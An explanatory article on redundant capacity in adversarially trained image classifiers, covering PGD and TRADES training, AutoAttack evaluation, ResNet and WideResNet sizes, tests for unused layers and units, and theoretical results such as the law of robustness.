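# Redundant capacity in adversarially trained networks: how it varies with network width and task difficulty

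## What do adversarial robustness and redundant capacity mean?

Adversarial training is a way of training a neural network so that small, deliberate changes to its input do not change its answer. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. An ordinarily trained classifier can label nearly every test picture correctly and still fail on copies that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial training reduces such failures by using altered pictures as training data. However, training takes longer, accuracy on unaltered pictures falls, and researchers usually choose large networks. Some of the parameters in these networks (the numbers adjusted during training, also called weights) seem to do little for robustness. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training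 via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, called this "redundant capacity for robustness" and took it as a sign that current training methods leave part of the network unused. How much redundant capacity there is, and whether it varies with network size and task difficulty, depends a good deal on how one measures robustness and redundancy.

### Attacks, and training against them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), illustrates this with a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after an attacker adds a faint pattern of noise.

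The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make to an input. Most experiments apply it to each pixel value separately (the ℓ∞ norm). Pixel values run from 0 to 255, or from 0 to 1 after rescaling, so a budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker raise or lower each red, green and blue value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Some experiments use the ℓ2 norm instead, which limits the combined size of all the changes.

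Attackers who can inspect the network find damaging changes through its gradient. Training already computes how the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is, responds to each weight. The same calculus gives its response to each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses this once, moving every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

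1. Start from the original picture plus a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the budget: wherever the total change exceeds ε, cut it back to ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

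In symbols, with Π for the projection, θ for the weights and y for the correct label, each round computes

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2. It may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 108, because the projection cuts 109 back. (The attack climbs the loss; the "descent" in its name refers to the negative of the loss.)

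Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this attack inside the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum in the formula is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation δ can cause on a picture x. The outer minimum is over the weights, so training looks for weights that make this worst-case loss low on average over the data. In practice, for each batch of pictures, the training program holds the weights fixed and runs PGD (seven steps of size 2 at ε = 8, in the paper's experiments on small colour photographs), then makes one ordinary weight update on the perturbed pictures. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, justifies that update for smooth functions. Neural networks do not quite meet its conditions, and PGD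 only approximates the maximum, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in the experiments. The paper also reported that very small networks learn nothing useful with this training, and the debate about capacity began with that finding.

TRADES, the main alternative objective, comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It keeps the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's output f(x) on that picture and its output f(x′) on the worst perturbed copy. Training minimises the average of L(f(x), y) + λ · max L(f(x), f(x′)), where λ, the robust regularisation weight, sets the strength of the penalty. (The original paper divides by λ where later work multiplies, so its "1/λ = 6" is λ = 6 here.) On the CIFAR-10 photographs, raising λ from 0.1 to 5 increased an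 18-layer network's accuracy under attack from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered its ordinary accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, the same change lowered ordinary accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues thought this was probably because the task is easier. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, write a general form in which λ multiplies the rise in loss under attack. At λ = 1 the ordinary loss cancels, leaving Mądry's objective.

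Zhang, Xing and their co-authors say that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (2026) finds that robust networks are also still substantially less accurate on ordinary inputs than ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture.

### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

Standard accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly with no attack. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. An attack can miss an allowed perturbation that would fool the network, so the measured figure depends on the attack and is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network had a standard accuracy of 87.3%. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps.

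Worse errors arise when the gradient is misleading. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced one cause to the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow, a problem researchers call gradient masking. Multiplying all the network's outputs by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions.

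Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss unaffected by the scale of the outputs. The third (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the fourth (Square Attack) searches at random without gradients. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 published networks and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, by more than ten points in 13 cases. The TRADES network dropped from 56.43% to 53.08%, and one defence dropped from a reported 31.4% to zero.

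The correction also differs between networks and can reverse their ranking. Two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with reported figures of 58% and 57.4% came out at 53.42% and 54.92%. A difference of about a point under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that one network is more robust than another. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's main leaderboard. Ten CIFAR-10 networks that *Auto-ART* (2026) took from that leaderboard ranged from 43.21% to 70.69% at ε = 8/255.

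### ResNets and WideResNets

Nearly all the networks in these studies are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the picture, and each filter produces one channel, a map of where its pattern occurs. Width is the number of channels per layer and depth is the number of layers.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) introduced the residual network, or ResNet, to make very deep networks trainable. A ResNet consists of blocks, usually of two convolutional layers each, and every block adds its input to the output of its layers: y = F(x) + x. Because x bypasses the layers through a "shortcut", a block whose F(x) is close to zero passes its input on almost unchanged. The blocks are grouped into four stages. From one stage to the next, the feature maps halve in height and width and the number of channels doubles, from 64 in the first stage to 512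 in the last. ResNet-18 has two blocks per stage, which makes 16 layers, plus an initial convolution and a final classification layer. ResNet-34 has three, four, six and three blocks in its four stages.

The WideResNet in *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) has three stages, with 16k, 32k and 64k channels, where k is the widening factor. In the name WRN-n-k, n is the number of convolutional layers, which equals 6N + 4 for N blocks per stage (*The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*, 2019). WRN-34-10 therefore has five blocks per stage and widths of 160, 320 and 640. It has been a common test network since 2018, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports results on it. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench listed in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) is a much larger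 network, WRN-94-16.

Widening a network adds parameters faster than deepening it does. A layer of 3 × 3 filters with 64 input and 64 output channels has 9 × 64 × 64 = 36,864 weights. If the network is ten times wider, the same layer has 9 × 640 × 640 = 3,686,400 weights, a hundred times as many, because it has ten times as many inputs and ten times as many outputs. Adding nine more layers of the original width would only multiply the count by ten. A few layers grow more slowly with width. The final classifier, for example, has a fixed number of outputs, so its weights grow only in proportion to the width.

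Zagoruyko and Komodakis's parameter counts grow approximately with the square of width and linearly with depth. At 40 layers, widening factors of 2, 4 and 8 give 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million parameters, about four times more at each doubling. At a widening factor of 10, networks with 16, 22 and 28 layers have 17.1, 26.8 and 36.5 million, an increase of 9.7 million for every six layers. A "larger network" can therefore be deeper, wider or both. For example, Zhu and colleagues tested ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and WRN-34-10, a series that first adds depth and then mostly width.

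### The datasets

Five collections of labelled pictures account for most of the evidence.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Image size in pixels | Training images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 10 | 28 × 28 | about 6,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | colour photographs | 10 | 32 × 32 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | colour photographs | 100 | 32 × 32 | 500 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | colour photographs | 200 | 64 × 64 | 500 |
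| ImageNet | colour photographs | 1,000 | usually cropped to 224 × 224 | about 1,300 |

Each move down this table is loosely a move to a harder task, and studies often treat it as one, but several things change together. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10 and a tenth as many examples per class, so a difference between the two could come from either. The usual perturbation budget changes too. Croce and Hein's ℓ∞ tests used 0.3 for MNIST, about 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. A bigger budget does not imply a harder task across datasets. The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 one, yet Mądry et al.'s MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest PGD attack they tried.

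### Four tests of redundancy

A parameter is redundant for robustness if changing or removing it causes little loss of robust accuracy. Researchers have tested for redundancy in at least four ways, and they first developed several of these on ordinarily trained networks, without attacks.

The most direct test for redundant capacity is to delete weights or whole units (single neurons or channels) and see whether the output changes. *Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) calls a unit prunable if removing it leaves the output unchanged. Another test is to reset a trained layer to the random values it had before training, as *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (Zhang, Bengio and Singer, 2019) did one layer at a time. A gentler test perturbs a layer's weights in the most damaging direction, up to a limit relative to their size, and records how much the loss rises. Zhu and colleagues'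 module robust criticality (MRC) is a measure of this kind, taken under adversarial attack. A final test looks for duplication, and *Frivolous Units* counts a unit as redundant when its activity across a dataset is a linear combination of the activities of other units in the same layer.

A network can pass one of these tests and fail another, as Casper and colleagues prove by construction. To illustrate, suppose a unit with activity u has an outgoing weight of 2, so it contributes 2u to the next layer. Two identical copies with outgoing weights of 51 and −49 would make the same total contribution. Each copy duplicates the other perfectly, but deleting either one leaves 51u or −49u instead of 2u, which severely distorts the output. Conversely, deleting a unit with an outgoing weight of zero doesn't change the output, even if no other unit resembles it. Something similar happens in trained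 networks. In two sets of networks that differed only in how the researchers drew the starting weights, extra width made one set much more tolerant of random deletions, while the other gained little tolerance but developed many more correlated units.

In a small network trained on MNIST, Zhang, Bengio and Singer could reset any layer except the first to its starting values with little harm. But when they gave any one layer new random values from the same distribution, accuracy fell to chance. The network still depended on the specific starting values of those layers, even though training had added little to them that it needed.

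A network may also be able to spare any one of several layers but not all of them at once. For a 152-layer ResNet on ImageNet, resetting a single residual block raised the error rate from 31.74% to 32.42% on average, across all blocks except the first in each stage. Training the network without any of those blocks gave an error rate of 41.50%. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding error rates were 8.54%, 8.74% and 9.23%, so removing all of those blocks gave only a slightly higher error rate than resetting one.

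## Why do wide and deep networks have capacity they do not use?

Large networks have spare capacity even when trained without adversarial attacks. One sign is that accuracy levels off as networks grow. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets of many widths and depths. At 14 layers, doubling the base width raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.0% to 94.1%. Going from eight to ten times the base width raised it only from 95.9% to 96.0%, though it added over 50% more parameters. On CIFAR-100, the first step raised accuracy from 67.8% to 72.9%, and the second from 80.0% to 80.2%.

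Wide and deep networks probably have unused capacity because training starts from random weights and changes them only as much as needed to fit the data. In theoretical work on extremely wide networks, the weights stay close to their starting values throughout training. In networks of practical size, Zhang, Bengio and Singer found that whether the weights stay close to those values depends on the layer.

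### Which layers need their training

Zhang, Bengio and Singer call a layer "ambient" if resetting it to its values from before training barely reduces accuracy, and "critical" otherwise. They set no fixed threshold because the contrast was sharp. The 2022 journal version renames ambient layers "robust", which here would suggest robustness to attack.

To see the effect of width, they trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. They then averaged the harm from resetting each layer except the first. On MNIST, the harm shrank as the layers became wider. They interpret this to mean that every layer of a narrow network has to learn, whereas the first layer of a wide one can learn enough for the others to work as random transformations. On CIFAR-10, the harm also shrank with width, but less. The two datasets have the same number of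 classes and similar numbers of training pictures, so this is a fairly clean comparison of an easy task with a harder one, although CIFAR-10 pictures contain about four times as many input values.

In convolutional networks without shortcuts, the critical layers were near the input. In ResNets, they were spread across the network, typically at the start of each stage, where the feature maps change size and the shortcut cannot pass its input on unchanged. Many ResNet-18 blocks that were not critical on CIFAR-10 were critical on ImageNet. For deeper ResNets, the table shows how many percentage points the error rate rose when Zhang and colleagues reset one residual block, averaged over all blocks except the first in each stage.

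| Network | Rise on CIFAR-10 | Rise on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.37 | 3.80 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.20 | 0.68 |

The harm is smaller in deeper networks and larger on the harder task. ResNet-50 has 12 of these blocks and ResNet-152 has 46, so each block is a smaller part of the deeper network. This explains only part of the drop, because the harm fell more than fivefold on both datasets while the number of blocks rose less than fourfold. The harm also varies widely between blocks. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the standard deviation across blocks was 5.36 points, which is more than the average, so a few blocks probably account for most of the harm.

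When Zhang and colleagues reset all the ambient layers of a network together, accuracy usually collapsed. They could reset up to about half without that collapse if they chose the layers carefully, for example every other one.

A layer that doesn't need training may still be useful. A ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet with those 46 blocks frozen at their random starting values had an error rate of 35.75%, almost six points lower than without the blocks. On CIFAR-10, freezing the blocks was hardly better than leaving them out. Most of these experiments used neither batch normalisation nor weight decay, two common training aids, but the split into ambient and critical layers remained clear when they were added.

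### A measure of how critical a layer is

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, replaced the two categories with a number. They examined each convolutional or linear layer separately and called it a module. Instead of resetting a module completely, they moved its weights part of the way back along a straight line to their starting values, then added random noise. Let θ⁰ be the starting weights and θᶠ the trained ones. Let α be the position on the line, from 0 at the start to 1 at the trained values, and let σ be the size of the noise. The criticality of module i is

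$$\mu_i = \min_{\alpha_i,\,\sigma_i} \frac{\alpha_i^2\,\lVert\theta_i^F-\theta_i^0\rVert^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where the minimum covers every combination that keeps the average training error below a threshold (10% in the main comparisons). Suppose two modules each moved a distance of 10 during training. If the first still works at α = 0.2 with noise of 0.1, its criticality is at most 0.04 × 100 / 0.01 = 400. If the second can go no further back than α = 0.9 with noise of 0.05, its criticality is 0.81 × 100 / 0.0025 = 32,400. The distance moved is the same in both cases. Indeed, when Chatterji and colleagues compared modules of a trained ResNet-18, distance from the starting weights did not separate the critical ones from the rest.

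The sum over all modules gives a criticality for the whole network. The argument for using it is that a network whose layers can return almost to their starting values is in effect limited to fewer functions, so it should generalise better, with test error closer to training error. Chatterji and colleagues derived a bound of this form, assuming that moving the weights back and adding noise does not improve test error. They then ranked nine architectures by criticality and by the measured gap between test and training error. The two rankings' agreement, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders), was 0.55 on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Ranking by parameter count instead gave 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and 0 on CIFAR-100.

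In their figures, eight of the nine architectures also had a higher criticality on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, the easier task. ResNet-18's rose about sevenfold, from 220,000 to 1.6 million.

The prediction failed for width, however. Across four ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, from the base width to eight times as wide, the gap between test and training error fell from 6.27% to 2.88% while criticality rose from 100,000 to 670,000. Every other measure compared also ranked these networks in the wrong order. Criticality relative to network size is more informative about spare capacity. The widest network had about 64 times as many parameters as the narrowest but less than seven times the criticality, so criticality per parameter fell by roughly nine-tenths.

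### Prunable and redundant units

Resetting a whole layer cannot reveal spare units inside a layer that the network needs. Casper and colleagues looked for these in networks from a quarter of the usual width to four times it. They measured two properties:

- **Prunability:** They deleted randomly chosen units in increasing numbers and checked how many test pictures kept their predicted labels. The prunable share is the share of units they could delete before a fifth of the labels changed.
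- **Redundancy:** They used principal component analysis, which finds a small set of combined signals that accounts for most of a layer's activity. If 60 signals account for 95% of the variation in a layer of 100 units, the other 40 units count as redundant.

The gain for each property is the factor by which the number of units with that property grows when the network's width doubles. An untrained network has an expected gain of 2, matching the growth in width, so a gain above 2 comes from training.

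In ResNet-18 and Inception-v3, two convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, the number of prunable units grew much faster than the network did, while the number of redundant units grew at roughly the same rate as the network. Across all the experiments, the gain was above 2 except for redundancy in Inception-v3 and prunability in 56-layer ResNets trained on random labels.

Even when the gain is above 2, most of the added units may not be prunable. Suppose 20 of a layer's 100 units are prunable and the gain is 2.5. Doubling the width gives 200 units, of which 50 are prunable, so 70 of the 100 added units are not. Casper and colleagues found that the number of units that failed each test also increased with width in every network, though it less than doubled. Random deletion probably also underestimates how many units can be removed, because a careful choice of units could remove more. Finding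 the best choice is NP-hard, which makes it impractical for networks of this size.

The experiments with random labels tested whether redundant units are a sign of good generalisation. Random labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can only memorise them. Networks of the usual width or wider fitted at least 99% of the training set, yet the number of redundant units still more than doubled with each doubling of width. Memorising the data evidently did not use up the extra units, so redundant units are not evidence that a network has learned anything general.

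Common regularisation methods (data augmentation, dropout and weight decay) had only modest effects on these trends. The starting weights mattered more. In small convolutional networks called AlexNets, the earlier trade-off between prunable and redundant units appeared when the researchers switched between standard initialisation schemes (Glorot, He and LeCun), which draw the weights with different variances. Whether the weights came from a bell-shaped or a uniform distribution made little difference.

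### Why a duplicate may not be removable

A trade-off between the two is possible because a unit can be redundant without being prunable. Casper and colleagues prove this by widening a network in several ways that leave its output exactly the same. Take a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activities u and output weights θ, so that its output is θᵀu. Duplicate every unit in that layer to get [u, u]. The simplest way to preserve the output is to give the second copy weights of zero:

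$$[\theta,\,0]^T[u,\,u] = \theta^T u$$

Each unit in the second copy is redundant, and deleting it changes nothing. Alternatively, choose a large constant b, add it to the weights of one copy, subtract it from those of the other, and halve both:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}[\theta+b,\;\theta-b]^T[u,\,u] = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta+b)^T u + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-b)^T u = \theta^T u$$

The terms in b cancel only while both copies are present. Deleting unit k from the second copy shifts the output by ½(b − θₖ)uₖ, so the damage grows with b. (The earlier example, with weights of 51 and −49, is the case θₖ = 2 and b = 100.) An engineer could still halve the layer by deleting the whole second copy and setting the first copy's weights back to θ. A pruning test that does not adjust the remaining weights would miss this spare capacity.

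A network can have excess capacity that neither the prunability test nor the redundancy test detects. Suppose each input has eleven binary digits, and the first is 1 if the other ten contain an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. If the correct label is the first digit, a network needs only one hidden unit to read it. A network could also label every input correctly with 1,024 hidden units, each detecting a different pattern of the other ten digits. No two of these units do the same job, but a far smaller network would give the same answers.

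### Runs of similar layers

Deep networks can also have whole layers that resemble one another. Nguyen and colleagues compared layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the pairs of pictures that produce similar responses in one layer also do so in the other. As the ResNets became wider or deeper, long runs of neighbouring layers appeared with very high scores, mostly in the last two of the three stages. They call this pattern "block structure".

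Block structure depended on capacity relative to the training data. With fewer training pictures, it appeared in narrower and shallower networks as well. On CIFAR-100 it appeared only at greater depths than on CIFAR-10, so the researchers added networks of 218 and 224 layers. Both datasets have 50,000 training pictures, so the total amount of data cannot explain that difference, but the number of classes or the number of pictures per class could.

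Two further experiments suggested that these runs of similar layers contributed little. In the first, the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer. Its accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer in networks without block structure, but hardly improved within a run of similar layers. In the second, they deleted residual blocks one at a time from the end of each stage. Networks with block structure, unlike those without it, lost little accuracy when the deletions came from the middle stage.

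A high CKA score is weak evidence that layers are redundant. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the high scores to a small group of pictures that caused very large activations. These pictures had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer network and white backgrounds in an identical network with different starting weights. Leaving the most dominant 10% of pictures out of the comparison removed the block structure in all three networks tested, and in one of them 1% was enough. Adding a penalty during training also prevented block structure, with no loss of accuracy. The deletion experiment is better evidence of redundancy because it measures accuracy directly.

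Recent work on language models suggests that similar layers can still be useful. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tracked the vector that represents each token (a word or part of a word) through the layers. In Pythia-410m, a small open model, most of the middle layers turned this vector by similarly small angles for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper Pythia models each middle layer turned it less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. They also estimated, from about 200 data points on the Chinchilla models, that the part of the loss that depends on depth is inversely proportional to depth to the power 1.2 ± 0.3, so doubling the depth roughly halves it.

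Liu and colleagues think the layers probably work by averaging. If many layers make the same correction with independent errors, the error of the average falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of layers. The loss depends on the square of that error, so it falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Small artificial networks reproduced this pattern, but the researchers could not rule out other mechanisms. If they are right, deleting one of many similar layers should do little harm, even though each added layer lowers the loss slightly.

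## Does adversarial training need more capacity than ordinary training?

Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks failed under adversarial training, and concluded that robustness takes significantly more capacity than ordinary accuracy. They gave a geometric reason. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can move an input anywhere inside a box around it. A robust classifier therefore has to put the whole box around each training point on the correct side of its decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes, while an ordinary classifier only has to put the point itself there.

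For example, suppose one class has points at (0, 0.5) and (6, 0.5), and the other has a point at (3, −0.5). The horizontal line y = 0 separates them. If the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1, every point becomes a 2 × 2 box. The boxes do not overlap, but the middle one reaches up to y = 0.5 and the outer two reach down to y = −0.5. No straight line can separate the classes, so the boundary has to bend around the middle box.

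### Small and large networks under attack

Mądry and colleagues tested the argument by varying network size. Their smallest MNIST network had convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a fully connected layer of 64 units. They repeatedly doubled all three numbers, up to 16 times the original width, and used a budget of 0.3.

Under PGD training, the small networks gave every picture the same label, although ordinary training could have made them accurate. A constant answer is wrong for about nine digits in ten, but no attack can make it worse. An accurate but fragile network can have a much higher adversarial loss than a constant one, so a network too small to be both accurate and robust may reach its lowest adversarial loss by ignoring its input.

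The MNIST results appeared only as graphs. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimated from them that robust accuracy jumped from roughly 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters, in the network four times as wide as the smallest. It reached roughly 95% at 3 million parameters.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues compared a simple ResNet with a version ten times wider. The last column gives the training loss, which is measured on attacked images for FGSM and PGD training.

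| Training | Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.00357 |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.00371 |
| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.00557 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

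The training losses are the best evidence here that adversarial training needs more capacity. The simple network already fitted the unaltered images almost perfectly, so widening it did not reduce that loss. Under PGD training, widening cut the loss about fiftyfold.

Much less of this improvement carried over to test pictures. Accuracy rose by 7.9 points without an attack but by only 2.1 points under PGD. The 2.1-point gain is small, given that it comes from comparing two networks using only PGD, and later work found that extra width can make predictions less stable under attack. The wide network evidently had enough capacity to fit the attacked training pictures, but it misclassified more than half of the attacked test pictures.

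### Tasks that need a more complex classifier

Robust classifiers may be hard to train because they need more capacity, more computation or more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in 2018 that robust learning needs more data in a simple theoretical model. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed tasks in which the obstacle is the complexity that a robust classifier needs, however much data or computation is available for training.

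In the first task, the label is +1 or −1, and each input coordinate independently equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite with probability 0.49. With enough coordinates, the sign of their total predicts the label very accurately. With 40,000 coordinates, the total averages 800 in the direction of the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 200. But an attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can shift the total by 20,000. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier (one that takes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold) is vulnerable in this task. A slightly more complex classifier, which first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1, undoes the attack completely.

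Similarly, the first layer of Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network had learned to apply thresholds to the pixels, and the network's other weights tended to be sparser. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one past the midpoint. This may be why robustness on MNIST takes so few parameters despite the large perturbation budget.

Rounding takes little computation, but robustness in Nakkiran's second task takes far more. Each input contains a string of n binary digits and one extra number that weakly encodes the label. The label is a function of the digits that takes exponential time to compute. An ordinary classifier can read the extra number instead, but an attacker can erase it with a small change, so a robust classifier has to compute the function. Nakkiran acknowledges that such a hard function is unlikely to occur in nature, so the example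 proves only that robust classification can require much more computation than ordinary classification.

In the first task, a linear classifier that sums more of the coordinates has higher standard accuracy but is more vulnerable to the attack. The rounding classifier does not have this trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. A trade-off observed in trained networks could therefore come from their limited complexity rather than from the task.

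### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke derived a minimum size that applies to a much wider range of tasks. Their result concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. If this is small, small perturbations can only change the output a little. Suppose a network f with p parameters is trained on n examples in d dimensions, and its mean squared error is below the noise level of the labels, σ², by a margin γ. Then with high probability, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors,

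$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A network needs only about n parameters to fit n d-dimensional examples, but at that size its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √d. Keeping that constant from growing with n and d takes about nd parameters.

The proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a smooth function stays close to its average on almost all inputs, so it rarely takes both +1 and −1 as values. If the n examples are labeled +1 or −1 at random, a single function with Lipschitz constant L therefore fits all of them with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent about exp(p) distinguishable functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. One of them is likely to fit the data only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

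The bound is close to the best possible. One can fit the data smoothly by placing a bump at each training point, with a height equal to that point's label. This takes d coordinates and one label for each of the n points, or n(d + 1) numbers.

The law rests on three main assumptions:

- **Inputs:** The examples are independent, and smooth functions of the inputs stay close to their average (a property called isoperimetry). Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have this property, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
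- **Labels:** The labels contain noise, and the network fits some of it. Without noise, a small and smooth function might fit the data perfectly.
- **Weights:** The output varies smoothly with the weights, whose size is limited. Bubeck and Sellke prove that networks of three or more layers can escape the law if their weights are unlimited. For two layers, Shmalo proved a version without this limit, up to a logarithmic factor, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026).

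Later papers relaxed the assumption about inputs, but their bounds are either weaker or apply under narrower conditions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any distribution on a bounded region, but its bound is only √(n/p), without the factor of d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) keeps the full bound for distributions with somewhat heavier tails, but only if a complexity measure that is always larger than p is at most 61n. For CIFAR-10, 61n is about 3 million, well below the size of the networks that researchers usually train for robustness.

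### Applying the law to CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each, so nd, the number of images times the values per image, is about 154 million. WRN-34-10 has about 46 million parameters, extrapolating from the growth in Zagoruyko and Komodakis's counts, which is about a third of what the law seems to require. Since parameters grow with the square of width, doubling the width halves the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, while doubling the depth reduces it by about 30%.

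However, 3,072 is probably far too high for d. Neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so real pictures vary in fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds when d is this smaller number, the "effective dimension". They cite estimates of slightly over 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet, but caution that the right value for the law may be higher, because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. For MNIST they assume 15 to 150, which gives a requirement of 1 to 10 million parameters. The networks in the experiments needed between 200,000 and 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call the comparison highly speculative.

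If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 30, nd would be 1.5 million and WRN-34-10 would be about 30 times larger than necessary. If it were 300, the network would be about three times larger than necessary. The law therefore cannot show whether this network has spare capacity unless someone measures the effective dimension in the sense the law requires.

The same uncertainty affects Bubeck and Sellke's suggestion that robust ImageNet networks need 10 to 100 billion parameters, one or two orders of magnitude more than existing networks had in 2021. They also assumed 14 million images, and using the usual 1,000-class training set of about 1.3 million would lower the estimate roughly tenfold.

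There are other reasons for caution. The law concerns training error and the steepest slope anywhere, measured in the ℓ2 norm, whereas most experiments measure accuracy on test images under ℓ∞ attacks. The law also may not apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. Size alone does not guarantee smoothness. Peter cites a 2023 result that random-feature models, a simple type, stay non-robust however many parameters they have, while another type becomes robust at about nd parameters.

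### Robust fitting and robust generalisation

The CIFAR-10 networks performed worse on new pictures than on the training set. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that classifying new data robustly can require a vastly different network size from classifying the training data robustly. Their bounds cover ReLU networks, the standard type in which each unit outputs zero when its total input is negative. The table gives the worst case over datasets whose classes are a fixed distance apart, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

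| Task | Sufficient parameters | Necessary parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fit N training points robustly | Nd | √(Nd) |
| Classify new points robustly | Exponential in d | Exponential in d |
| The same, for data on a k-dimensional surface | Exponential in k | Exponential in k |

The result in the second row holds even when a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly. The proof extends the three-box example to many dimensions. Li and colleagues place points on a grid and move each one slightly above or below a flat surface, depending on its class. Without an attack, the surface classifies every point correctly. An attacker can push every point back onto the surface, so a robust classifier has to encode the label of each grid position separately. A grid with five positions along each of nine directions already has almost two million points, and their labels can follow any pattern.

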